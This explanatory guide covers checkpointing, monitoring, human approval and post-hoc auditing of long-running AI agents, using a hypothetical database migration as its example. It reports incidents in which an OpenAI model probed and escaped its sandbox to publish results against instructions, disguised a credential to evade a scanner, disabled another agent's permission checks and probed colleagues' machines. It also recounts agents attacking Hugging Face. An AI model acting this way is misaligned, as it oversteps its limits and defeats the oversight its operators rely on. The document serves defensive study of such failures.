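None of these systems can retract an email. Cordon reduces the problem by holding outgoing actions in an *outbox* until it has checked the whole task, and it cancels them if the check fails. But once it has sent a message, it can only record that it did so and help with a correction. An outbox is also awkward in a run of several days, because the agent can't get an approval without first sending the request. The migration would therefore need many small transactions, perhaps one per table.

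A rollback can also cause an agent to repeat an outside action, because the restored history no longer includes it. *ACRFence* (2026) keeps a separate log of irreversible tool calls that survives a restore. When the agent makes a call afterwards, a model compares it with the log:

- If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action.
- If it differs in substance, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run.
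- If it reuses a permit that the agent has already spent, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

The comparison can be wrong because a model makes it. For a few dangerous tools, fixed rules and a count of how often the agent has used each approval would be more reliable.

The least visible gap is on the server that runs the model. To save time, a server can keep its processed form of earlier text, called the *key/value cache*, and reuse it for the next call. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when an application discards a rejected step but keeps using the old cache. The rejected step named an unauthorised recipient, and the agent then had to send a sensitive file to the correct recipient.

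The researchers tested seven open models on nine cases each. In 25 of the 63 cases, the agent sent the file to the unauthorised recipient, although the new request didn't include the recipient's name. Two models did this in every case, and three never did. After the researchers rebuilt the cache from the cleaned history, none of the models did it.

An auditor who read the saved request for one of the 25 cases would find no explanation for the agent's choice, because the cause was in the cache. The problem arises only when an application keeps using the same server session after a rollback. Caches that reuse only passages exactly matching the current request are safe. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine what hosted providers do internally. A firm that runs its own model can rebuild the cache after every rollback. For models it doesn't run, Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the server's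 session and cache identifiers with the restored snapshots, or noting that the server doesn't disclose them.

### Why a replay isn't proof

People use "replay" for two procedures. The harness can *replay recorded outputs*, stepping through the stored model responses and tool results without calling the model again, or it can *rerun the model*, which generates new responses.

Replaying recorded outputs gives the same sequence every time. It helps an auditor follow the run and can reveal faults in the harness, such as a summary inserted in the wrong place. AgentRewind uses this method to restore the part of a run before a checkpoint without sending the same network requests again. But a replay repeats any false entries in the log and provides no new evidence about why the model chose an action.

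A rerun can provide such evidence, but it may take a different path because models usually choose each word partly at random and the environment may have changed. OpenAI reran situations in which a long-running model had misbehaved, to test whether its new safeguards would catch the misbehavior. It warned in a footnote that the model might not repeat the same actions, because of randomness and because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environment perfectly.

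Zhuang and colleagues ran 656 combinations of task, model and strategy three times each. All three runs had the same outcome in 74.7% of the combinations. In the rest, at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. Even runs with the same outcome can take different steps to reach it.

Small differences add up in a long run. Suppose a rerun has a 99.9% chance of choosing an equivalent action at each call if all earlier actions matched. Its chance of following the original through all 4,000 calls of the migration is 0.999^4000, or about 2%. If a rerun from Monday doesn't delete the orders table, the auditor therefore learns almost nothing about what happened on Thursday.

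She can learn more from a checkpoint saved just before the deletion, because she can rerun that one call many times, as in a counterfactual test. She still needs the log to establish what the agent did on Thursday.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take up time, but if they are too far apart, a crash destroys more work. In 1974, John Young published a simple approximation for the best interval between checkpoints:

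T = √(2CM),

where C is the time one checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures.

Young's formula minimizes the total running time lost to saving and crashes. Saving takes about C/T of the running time. A crash happens on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys about T/2 of work. Dividing this by the time between failures, M, gives a loss of about T/(2M) of the running time. The total is lowest when the two fractions are equal, which gives the formula.

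If a checkpoint takes 2 minutes and the system fails every 8 hours on average, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 480), or about 44 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then take about 9% of the running time. They would take about 15% with a checkpoint every 15 minutes and about 14% with one every two hours, so the exact interval doesn't matter much. The time each checkpoint takes matters more. If it took one second, the best interval would be 4 minutes. Crab gets much of this benefit by saving while the agent waits for the model's next response. The formula assumes that failures happen at random and that a checkpoint takes much less time than the average gap between failures.

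Young's formula minimises lost time, but it doesn't ensure that checkpoints capture what a reviewer needs. With one checkpoint every 44 minutes, the migration would produce about 140 over roughly 100 hours. The last one before the orders deletion would be 22 minutes old on average, or about 14 model calls, so it might not include the decision record or the row counts from 13:55.

The harness should therefore also save a checkpoint whenever the agent changes its plan and before each action it can't undo. These are the same 45 moments that need a decision record. At 2 minutes each, the extra checkpoints add 90 minutes to the run, about 1.5%. They are also good times for a person to approve the next step.

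A checkpoint saved before the deletion preserves the evidence about the decision, but not the orders table, which is on the database server. To reverse the deletion, the firm would need a separate copy of the table.

Standard tools need some adjustment for this. By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint after every 500,000 tokens, but it waits for the current turn to end, so a three-hour copy command could delay the next checkpoint by up to three hours. An agent can also request a checkpoint, which would be useful just before a deletion. If a checkpoint fails, Inspect normally logs a warning and lets the run continue. This is reasonable for timed checkpoints, but before an irreversible action the harness should wait until the save succeeds.

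The firm can delete most timed checkpoints once newer ones exist, and keep the 45 saved at decisions for as long as someone might dispute the work. It should encrypt the checkpoints, since they may contain customer data. Inspect's default storage method encrypts them, but its alternative writes unencrypted archives. Someone should restore a checkpoint on a spare machine before the run starts on Monday, because a missing folder or a stopped background job is much easier to fix then than after a crash on Thursday.

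## Reviewing a run while it is still going

At 14:09 on Thursday, the checkpoint had been saved and the orders table was still in place, so a person could have stopped the deletion. Making the agent ask before every action is the simplest way to give people that chance, but it works badly over a long run. The reviewer sees one step at a time, although the harm may come from how the steps combine, and she has to answer so many requests that she stops reading them closely.

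### When every step looks acceptable

Suppose on Tuesday the agent asks for a database account with wider rights, because copying is slow with its current account. On Wednesday it asks to save a script that removes tables after copying them. On Thursday it asks to schedule the script to run overnight. Each request has a sensible purpose, and a busy reviewer would probably approve all three. Together they let the script delete old tables without the data manager's confirmation, because the script doesn't use the delete tool and so never triggers that tool's approval check.

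The reviewer would have to remember Tuesday's account and Wednesday's script to notice this on Thursday, because the request contains only a scheduling command.

### What OpenAI's long-running model did

In July 2026, OpenAI described problems of this kind with a model it had built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of employees, monitored its use, and saw behaviour that its pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed.

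In one incident, an AI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it tried to follow the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, where anyone can read them. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the result.

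OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, which no rollback could have undone. Six later record submissions cite the post, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced during another company's test.

A barrier that stops nearly every attempt may still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will.

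In another incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to get those solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it recognised a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It said openly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A reviewer who saw the whole sequence would have easily understood it, but models aren't always so candid in their reasoning.

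### The pause and the new safeguards

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. The company turned the incidents into new tests and found that improvements on those tests carried over to real use. It also gave users a better view of long sessions and the actions in them.

OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs lengthened. After it trained the model to address this, the model stuck to its instructions for longer. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the instructions had disappeared from the model's input or the model had stopped following instructions it still received. A firm therefore shouldn't treat such training as a replacement for pinning the deletion rule.

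The largest change was a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and resumes the work if the alarm was false. In the migration, such a monitor could connect the wider account, the script and the schedule if all three were in its input and it detected the pattern.

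When OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. Its examples include these:

- The model started a second coding agent with the permission checks switched off, although it didn't need to.
- It explored other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees.
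- When its commands hung, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it ran.

The command in the last example was harmless only because it failed. During the migration, the same command could have stopped the job that was checking the copied customer records.

All of this comes from OpenAI, the developer, which gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or count of the situations replayed. Without those figures, "considerably more" could describe a good monitor or a mediocre one that replaced almost nothing. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account. That is mildly reassuring, but a circumvention that got past the monitor might also have escaped OpenAI's notice.

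### How well models review long traces

A monitor's accuracy on short transcripts seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy on a week of work. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger placed transcripts containing a subtly dangerous action after 800,000 tokens of harmless coding. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as when they received the transcript alone.

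Dangerous actions in the middle of a long transcript were the hardest to detect, according to *Classifier Context Rot*. Detection fell to 5% for a model that didn't reason before answering when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the dangerous transcript and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Checking repeatedly as the transcript grew also helped, because the monitor could catch the action while it was still recent. Reminders after every tool call helped with obvious attacks but not subtle ones.

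These three models already have successors, which may do better. But each attack in the test took up only a short stretch of the transcript, and an attack spread over three days could be harder to catch.

Other tests found the same decline on different tasks, some with much shorter runs. In *StepShield* (2026), a model judge's score for catching misbehaviour early fell from 0.71 on runs of 3–8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15–20 steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods found the step that caused a failure 35–50% of the time on short runs and less than 15% of the time on long ones, while the paper's own method stayed above 20%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of runs, models lost more accuracy at locating the first error than at judging individual steps. A firm should therefore expect an automated reviewer to be less reliable at finding where a problem began than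 at judging whether a given step looks wrong.

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help. The judge in *StepShield* scored 0.59 with the five preceding steps and 0.55 with the entire history. The difference is small and comes from a single test, and five steps of history would never include Monday's deletion rule. But the migration produces up to 1.4 million tokens of distinct text, more than a million-token window can hold. A monitor that tried to follow all of it would need its own summaries, which could also omit the rule.

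A better input would probably be the recent steps plus a short, verbatim list of standing instructions, approvals and recorded decisions. Telling the monitor exactly what to look for also helps. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine language models whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A program of about 20 lines got every case right, while the models averaged around 60%. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models were older and the task was narrow, but the change adds only one sentence to a prompt.

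Xu also cites a study of attacks spread across several code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes cut the share of attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. This monitor did substantially better than monitors that only received more history.

### Checking the order of events in code

Many rules for a long run concern order, such as "no deletion until the data manager confirms". Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested how well language models judge such rules. They generated sequences of random events and asked the models whether event B ever followed event A, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 steps and were close to guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this simple rule well, but on rules with many branches they also got worse at longer gaps.

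Accuracy also fell as the researchers raised the number of rules from 1 to 20. If the migration's deletion rule applies separately to 30 tables, the judge has 30 rules to follow at once.

Their alternative splits the work. A model labels what happened at each step, and ordinary code applies the rule to the labels. The code uses *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For the orders table, the deletion rule is

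¬delete U confirm,

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". After each step, the code works out what the rest of the run must still satisfy:

- If neither event has happened, the rule carries over unchanged.
- If the confirmation arrives, the run has satisfied the rule.
- If the deletion comes first, the run has violated the rule, and the code reports the step.

Strictly, the formula also requires that a confirmation eventually comes, but its absence isn't a violation while one could still arrive. The code carries the remaining rule forward and never has to search the history, so the gap between Monday's instruction and Thursday's deletion doesn't affect it.

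Alamdari and colleagues compared the methods on logs from agents in three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking and a science experiment. Code combined with a small labelling model outperformed the largest models judging on their own. Giving these judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably improve their results, so they evidently had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

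The weak point is the labels, which were 98–99% accurate in the science setting and 87–99% in cooking, but only 77–79% for truck deliveries. Even at 98% accuracy, a run of 4,000 calls would contain about 80 mislabelled steps. One message wrongly labelled as a confirmation would satisfy the rule for the rest of the run. For approvals, the label can come straight from the data manager's form or button. The formula also treats the rule as settled after one confirmation, so the harness still needs to count how often the agent has used the approval.

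The same researchers let their monitor intervene before a violation. It sampled possible next steps and estimated the risk of a violation within three steps. It then reminded the agent of the rule, chose a safer response, or switched to a model instructed to comply. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

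Code can check only precisely written rules. "Don't look for ways around a block" is hard to express as a formula, so the migration would still need a model to assess intent.

### The reviewer's workload

Approving all 4,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take a person 33 hours, most of a working week. The agent also works at night, so it would often wait until morning for permission to read a file.

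An automated monitor can check every call and pass on only the ones it flags. Suppose a run of 4,000 calls includes two bad ones, and the monitor detects 90% of bad calls but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it raises about 40 false alarms and 1.8 real ones, so about 4% of its alarms are real. If its chances of detecting the two bad calls are independent, it also has a 19% chance of missing at least one.

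Better detection hardly improves this proportion. A monitor that caught both bad steps every time would still raise about 42 alarms, 5% of them real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 6 alarms, nearly a third of them real. Checking only the 45 recorded decisions helps even more. If both bad steps are among them, the monitor raises about 2 alarms, and roughly 80% of alarms are real. However, it misses anything that goes wrong outside those decisions.

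Forty false alarms in a week are manageable for one migration, but handling them would be a full-time job at a firm with a hundred such runs. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in monitoring centres report burnout. They also point out that judging an alarm about an agent often takes someone who knows the business. For instance, only the data manager may know whether "the old tables" in a message included the payments table.

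Monitoring also takes computing power. An automatic filter on Anthropic's models at first added 23% to the computing power needed to run them. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier check only on what the light one flagged. A long run could use the same arrangement, with code checking every step and a strong model reading the flagged parts in context.

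### Whether approval becomes routine

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

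Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of a customer database. An automated check can also catch a single dangerous command more easily than a series of individually reasonable ones. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% fits what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", and the migration would involve thousands of requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

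When Claude presented a plan instead of a command, users rejected it 39% of the time. They evidently read the plans, though the rejections may just reflect that a plan offers more to disagree with.

Experienced users seem to replace approval with supervision. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported, and that the share rose above 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervision is sensible when someone is at the keyboard, but it won't help when a run continues overnight with nobody watching.

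The wording of approval requests is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people often don't understand the permission requests they see.

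Letting people set their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

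The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made its request. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A firm should therefore decide in advance wherever it can, with rules such as "never delete a table that lacks a recorded confirmation". A rule like "ask before deleting" still depends on how carefully someone reads the request.

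### Reviewing by decision

When *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The records from the earlier steps make this possible. For the migration, the review could work like this:

1. Before the run, a reviewer reads the plan, the standing instructions and the assumption register, and marks every kind of action that the agent can't undo.
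2. During the run, code checks the order of approvals and actions at every step. A model monitor reads for intent and can pause the session.
3. Before each irreversible action, the agent stops at a *gate*, a point it can't pass until the required checks are complete and a person has approved.
4. When the agent changes its plan, the reviewer reads the decision record and compares the new plan with the old one. The agent can continue with reversible work in the meantime.
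5. Each day, the reviewer reads a random sample of the remaining steps.

At each gate, the reviewer should ask which assumptions the harness has re-checked since the agent last relied on them. The data manager's confirmation at 11:52 was a gate of sorts, but it covered only permission. Nobody asked about the backups. A fuller request at 14:09 might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
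| Effect | Permanently deletes the old orders table |
| Standing instruction | "Delete nothing until the data manager confirms" |
| Confirmation | Thursday 11:52, orders table only, not yet used |
| Assumptions re-checked | Row counts match (13:55) |
| Assumptions not re-checked | Backups run nightly (last checked Monday 09:40) |
| Changed since the last gate | Agent will delete without making a copy first |
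| If the reviewer doesn't answer | The table stays, and the agent works on something else |

The fifth row gives the reviewer a specific reason to refuse the request. She sends it back, the harness reads the scheduler's configuration file, and the agent learns that backups are now weekly. If the harness re-checks every assumption before making the request, the row is empty and she can concentrate on whether the plan makes sense.

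The daily sample is meant to catch repeated mistakes. If the reviewer reads 100 of the remaining 3,955 calls over the week, she has only about a 2.5% chance of finding any particular bad call. But if the agent repeats a mistake, such as skipping row counts, in 3% of its calls, she has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Spending 5 minutes on each of the 45 decisions, 3 minutes on each of 42 alarms and 30 seconds on each sampled call would take about 6.7 hours, or 80 minutes a day. That is a fifth of the time needed to approve every call, and much of it is spent on the most important choices.

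Software can help a reviewer navigate a run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that divides a run into phases, places sub-agents and compactions on a shared timeline, and links every label to its source. In the paper's example, the main agent made 554 tool calls and started sub-agents 79 times. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's transcript would have missed most of what happened. The tool works on finished transcripts, so a firm would probably have to apply it after each session. Models assign many of the labels, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that a label can be wrong even when several models agree on it.

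### What an interruption costs

Gates slow the run down. If the reviewer takes an hour on average to answer and the agent waits idle, 30 deletions add 30 hours to a run of about 100 hours. The agent can avoid most of this delay by requesting approval early and working on another table while it waits. The reviewer could also approve several deletions at once, as long as the request lists each table and the harness rechecks the assumptions just before each deletion.

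Too many gates can also reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose attention declines with every request. In this model, sending them every request can produce a worse outcome than sending fewer, because they are tired when the dangerous one arrives. The result comes from a simulation, but Anthropic's testers behaved in roughly this way.

The rule for when to check an assumption also applies to gates, with one more factor. A gate is worth having when p × q × L > c, where p is now the chance that the action is wrong and q is the chance that the reviewer notices. Suppose 2% of proposed deletions are wrong and each interruption costs $50. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, the gate is worth having when the possible loss exceeds $5,000. If she is so used to approving that she catches only 5%, the loss must exceed $50,000.

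Losing customer orders could easily cost more than $5,000, so the deletion gates are worthwhile if the reviewer stays attentive. A gate before every file edit isn't worthwhile, because the agent can restore the file from a checkpoint. The firm could also make some of the deletions reversible. The agent could rename the old orders table on Thursday, and the firm could delete it a month later if nobody had needed it. Renaming the table wouldn't free the space for the invoices table, but where space isn't short, the agent could continue without waiting for approval.

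## Reconstructing a decision after the run

Suppose the firm had no gate before deletions, and the agent deleted the orders table at 14:10 after the data manager had confirmed. A week later, an engineer finds that the new database has every order but none of the delivery notes. The latest backup of the old table is from Monday night, so the notes written between Tuesday and Thursday are gone. The auditor has to find out why the agent deleted the table without copying it first.

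### From the action to a finding

She works through six steps in order:

1. *Fix the action and its time.* She picks one action and confirms when it happened from a record the agent doesn't control, such as the database server's log. "The agent mishandled the orders" is too vague to investigate.
2. *Recover the model's input at that moment.* She rebuilds what the model received, including summaries and loaded memories, and leaves out anything that arrived later.
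3. *Trace each input to its source.* For every fact or permission behind the decision, she finds where it came from and whether it was still valid.
4. *Find the latest point at which a different choice was open.* She works backwards from the action to the last moment when the agent, the harness or a person could still have prevented it.
5. *Test rival explanations.* She writes down what each explanation predicts, then checks the predictions.
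6. *State what can't be known.* She names the missing record wherever a question stays open.

Establishing first what the model received lets her judge the decision by the information available at 14:10. Otherwise, because she already knows that the backup schedule changed, she might read the agent's note about nightly backups as an obvious mistake. Finding the latest open choice is useful because a check at that point would have prevented the loss whatever had gone wrong earlier.

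### With a plain tool log

If the harness logged only tool calls and their results, these are the relevant entries:

| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:40 | Read the backup scheduler's configuration file | Success |
| Thursday 13:55 | Count rows in the old and new orders tables | Counts match |
| Thursday 14:10 | Delete the old orders table | Success |

The first step takes a minute, but the second can't be completed because the log doesn't include the model's inputs. The harness had compacted the context five times by Thursday afternoon, so the auditor can't tell whether the context still contained the backup schedule or the deletion rule.

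The data manager's sent mail fills one gap in the log. It contains her 11:52 message, which proves that she gave permission but not that the agent had received the message when it deleted the table.

The entry from Monday morning suggests that the agent was counting on nightly backups. That guess is right, but the log would look the same if the agent had lost all information about backups and skipped the copy to save three hours. The difference matters because rechecking the backup schedule before each deletion would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. If asked now, the agent could only guess at its earlier reasoning.

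Because nobody saved the model's inputs, she can only report that the permission existed and that the reason for skipping the copy is unknown.

### With full records

With the transfer records, decision records and saved inputs from the earlier sections, she can continue.

The action record and the database server's log both show the time as 14:10:07. She rebuilds the input to model call 2,970 and finds the deletion rule, the data manager's confirmation, the matching row counts and memory note 14, "Backups of the old tables run nightly."

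The source links lead from note 14 to the configuration file that the agent read on Monday at 09:40. The scheduler's change history shows that another team switched the backups to weekly on Tuesday, and the backup store contains no backup from Tuesday or Wednesday night. Decision record D-31 is therefore incorrect where it says that last night's backup already contained the table.

The last chance to choose differently came at 14:09, when the agent filed D-31. The harness could still have held the delete command until someone reread the configuration file.

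She then tests four explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent relied on the old backup note | Without the note, the agent usually copies the table first | It skips the copy in 19 of 20 reruns with the note and 4 of 20 without it |
| The agent skipped the copy to save three hours | If copying takes only minutes, the agent usually copies the table | It still skips the copy in 18 of 20 reruns |
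| A summary had dropped the deletion rule | The rule is missing from the input | The rule is there word for word |
| The agent mistook some other message for the confirmation | The approval record points to a different message | It points to the message of 11:52, which names the orders table |

Her finding might read:

> The agent had permission to delete the orders table. It didn't copy the table first, most likely because its input included a note that backups ran nightly. The note stopped being true on Tuesday, and nobody rechecked it. Reruns support this explanation but can't prove what caused the single call on Thursday. No record shows whether the other team knew that an agent depended on the schedule.

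The last two sentences show the reader how far to trust the rest. They also show that the firm doesn't yet keep a record of who depends on the backup schedule.

### How well models find the faulty step

Reviewing a run like this takes a person hours, so researchers have tried using language models for part of the work. The task is called *failure attribution*, and the usual goal is to find the *decisive error*, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

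Who&When, a benchmark published in May 2025, collects logs of failed runs in which several agents worked together. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods named the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. They add that long-context models also did badly on TRAIL, a set of traces in which people had marked the errors.

DeFA tries to follow the path of an error through the run:

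1. A model maps which steps used content from which earlier steps.
2. It picks out steps that may have violated the task's requirements.
3. For each of these, it traces where the content came from and whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the problem.
4. It compares the candidates and asks of each one whether a correct alternative was available and would have rescued the run.

For long runs, DeFA reads one segment in full at a time alongside summaries of the others. The table gives results on the 184 runs of Who&When, all with the same recent model, GLM-5.2. The first three rows are the original methods from 2025.

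| Method | Exact step (%) | Within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9 | 68.5 |
| Judge one step at a time | 27.2 | 60.9 |
| Narrow down by halves | 31.5 | 60.9 |
| ErrorProbe, the best competitor on exact steps | 43.5 | 65.2 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 71.7 |

Newer models evidently explain part of the improvement since 2025, because one of the original methods now reaches 31.5%. The right-hand column shows that if an auditor only wants to know where to start reading, giving a model the whole log works almost as well as DeFA.

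Length is the main problem. On the longest runs in the benchmark, between 33 and 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, compared with 1–3% for random guessing. The migration has 4,000 model calls, and nothing in these results suggests that accuracy would recover at that length.

DeFA did better on Who&When Pro, where it found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text-based runs. Researchers had planted the errors in those runs, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one an agent made itself.

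When Deng and colleagues gave the model the same candidate steps without the links between them, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. DeFA has to infer these links from text, and the model can miss some or invent others. A harness that records the links as they happen removes that source of error, which is probably one reason Shah and Kathrotia could locate so many of their planted faults from their transfer records.

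*DCFA* (2026) notes that a competing method tends to pick visible errors, such as failed tool calls and bad formatting, which are often minor. In the migration, no tool call failed and the deletion reported success, so such a method would probably miss the deletion. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that benchmarks supply the correct answer to each task, which real investigators often don't have.

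### When no single step explains the failure

The definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting one step would have saved the run. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) tested something close to this with coding agents by looking for important false statements in their reasoning, correcting them one at a time and replaying the run from each correction.

Of the 188 failed runs, 127 contained at least one important false statement, and 47 of these contained several. In those 47 runs, 91 of 102 single corrections fixed the defect linked to the statement, but only 9 made the whole task succeed. In the 80 runs with one false statement, correcting it made 12 of them succeed. The other 61 failed runs contained no important false statement, and the agent seems to have introduced some defects while editing, even where its reasoning was sound.

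If an auditor asks a model for the faulty step, the model will name one even when the run had three independent faults. She should ask for several candidates and check each one separately.

The orders table raises a different difficulty. Monday's note was correct when the agent wrote it, but a change outside the run made it false on Tuesday. A method that can only choose among the steps in a trace would have to select Thursday's decision, which is defensible but leaves out Tuesday's change. She found that change only because she followed the note to its source and checked the source's history.

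### Silent failures in code repair

These benchmarks start from runs that visibly failed. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) instead studies *silent failures*, in which an agent's repair passes the available checks but still contains a security vulnerability. The migration also failed silently, since the row counts matched and the deletion succeeded.

The researchers ran six agent frameworks with six models on software repair tasks. Among 3,684 usable runs, people confirmed 95 silent failures. The researchers then looked for the *origin* of each failure, the earliest turn at which the recorded work departed from the security goal. A model scored the security reasoning at each turn and had to support every score above zero with a word-for-word quotation. It received the run only up to that turn, so later outcomes couldn't influence its scores for early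 decisions. A fixed rule combined these scores with the history of the files.

| Origin | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent never addressed a security requirement | 51 |
| The agent chose an inadequate defence | 37 |
| The code change itself | 5 |
| Undetermined | 2 |

In 73 of the 95 cases, the vulnerable code was already in the file the agent received. The agent never changed that code, so comparing the file before and after the repair would not have revealed the vulnerability. The agent wrote the vulnerable code itself in 19 cases, and in 14 of those the vulnerability originated before the edit. In the other five, the agent wrote its patch in a single message, so the trace had no earlier turn.

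Part of this pattern follows from the rule, which allowed an origin only at or before the faulty edit. Nobody checked the origins against human judgement. Two different models agreed on the type of origin in 92% of the cases that both could place, and on the exact turn in 78%. Bai and colleagues warn that an origin isn't proof of a cause, since intervening at that turn might not have prevented the vulnerability.

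An auditor who reads only the faulty edit will often miss the decision behind it. She is more likely to find that decision if the harness saved intermediate versions of the files. The two models agreed on the exact turn in one of four cases where the trace kept only the final file, and in 30 of 33 where the agent had edited the files just once. But the first group has only four cases, and extra edits can make the origin harder to find even when every version is saved.

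### How failures change as tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called HORIZON to find out where and why agents break down on longer tasks. They lengthened tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. They then collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

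As tasks grew longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came sooner on websites than in databases. Planning errors and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew. A planning error can also do more damage in a longer run, because more of the later work depends on it. In one database example, the agent deleted a backup before it had finished transferring the data, which left no way to recover when the migration failed.

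HORIZON distinguishes two failures that look identical in a tool log. In *catastrophic forgetting*, an instruction is still in the context but the model overlooks it. In a *memory limitation*, the instruction is no longer in the context. An auditor can tell them apart only by recovering the model's input.

A language model assigned most of the failure labels. On 40 traces, it agreed with one human at a kappa of 0.84, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear. The agents tested are more than a year old, and current ones can probably handle longer tasks before they break down.

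### What the Hugging Face records allowed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to explain the agents' behaviour.

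They had two main sets of records. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Most of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

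Three people couldn't read that much in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. The most useful method was to match each message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The auditor of the migration could run the same test by drawing random entries from the database server's log and looking for each one in the harness's log.

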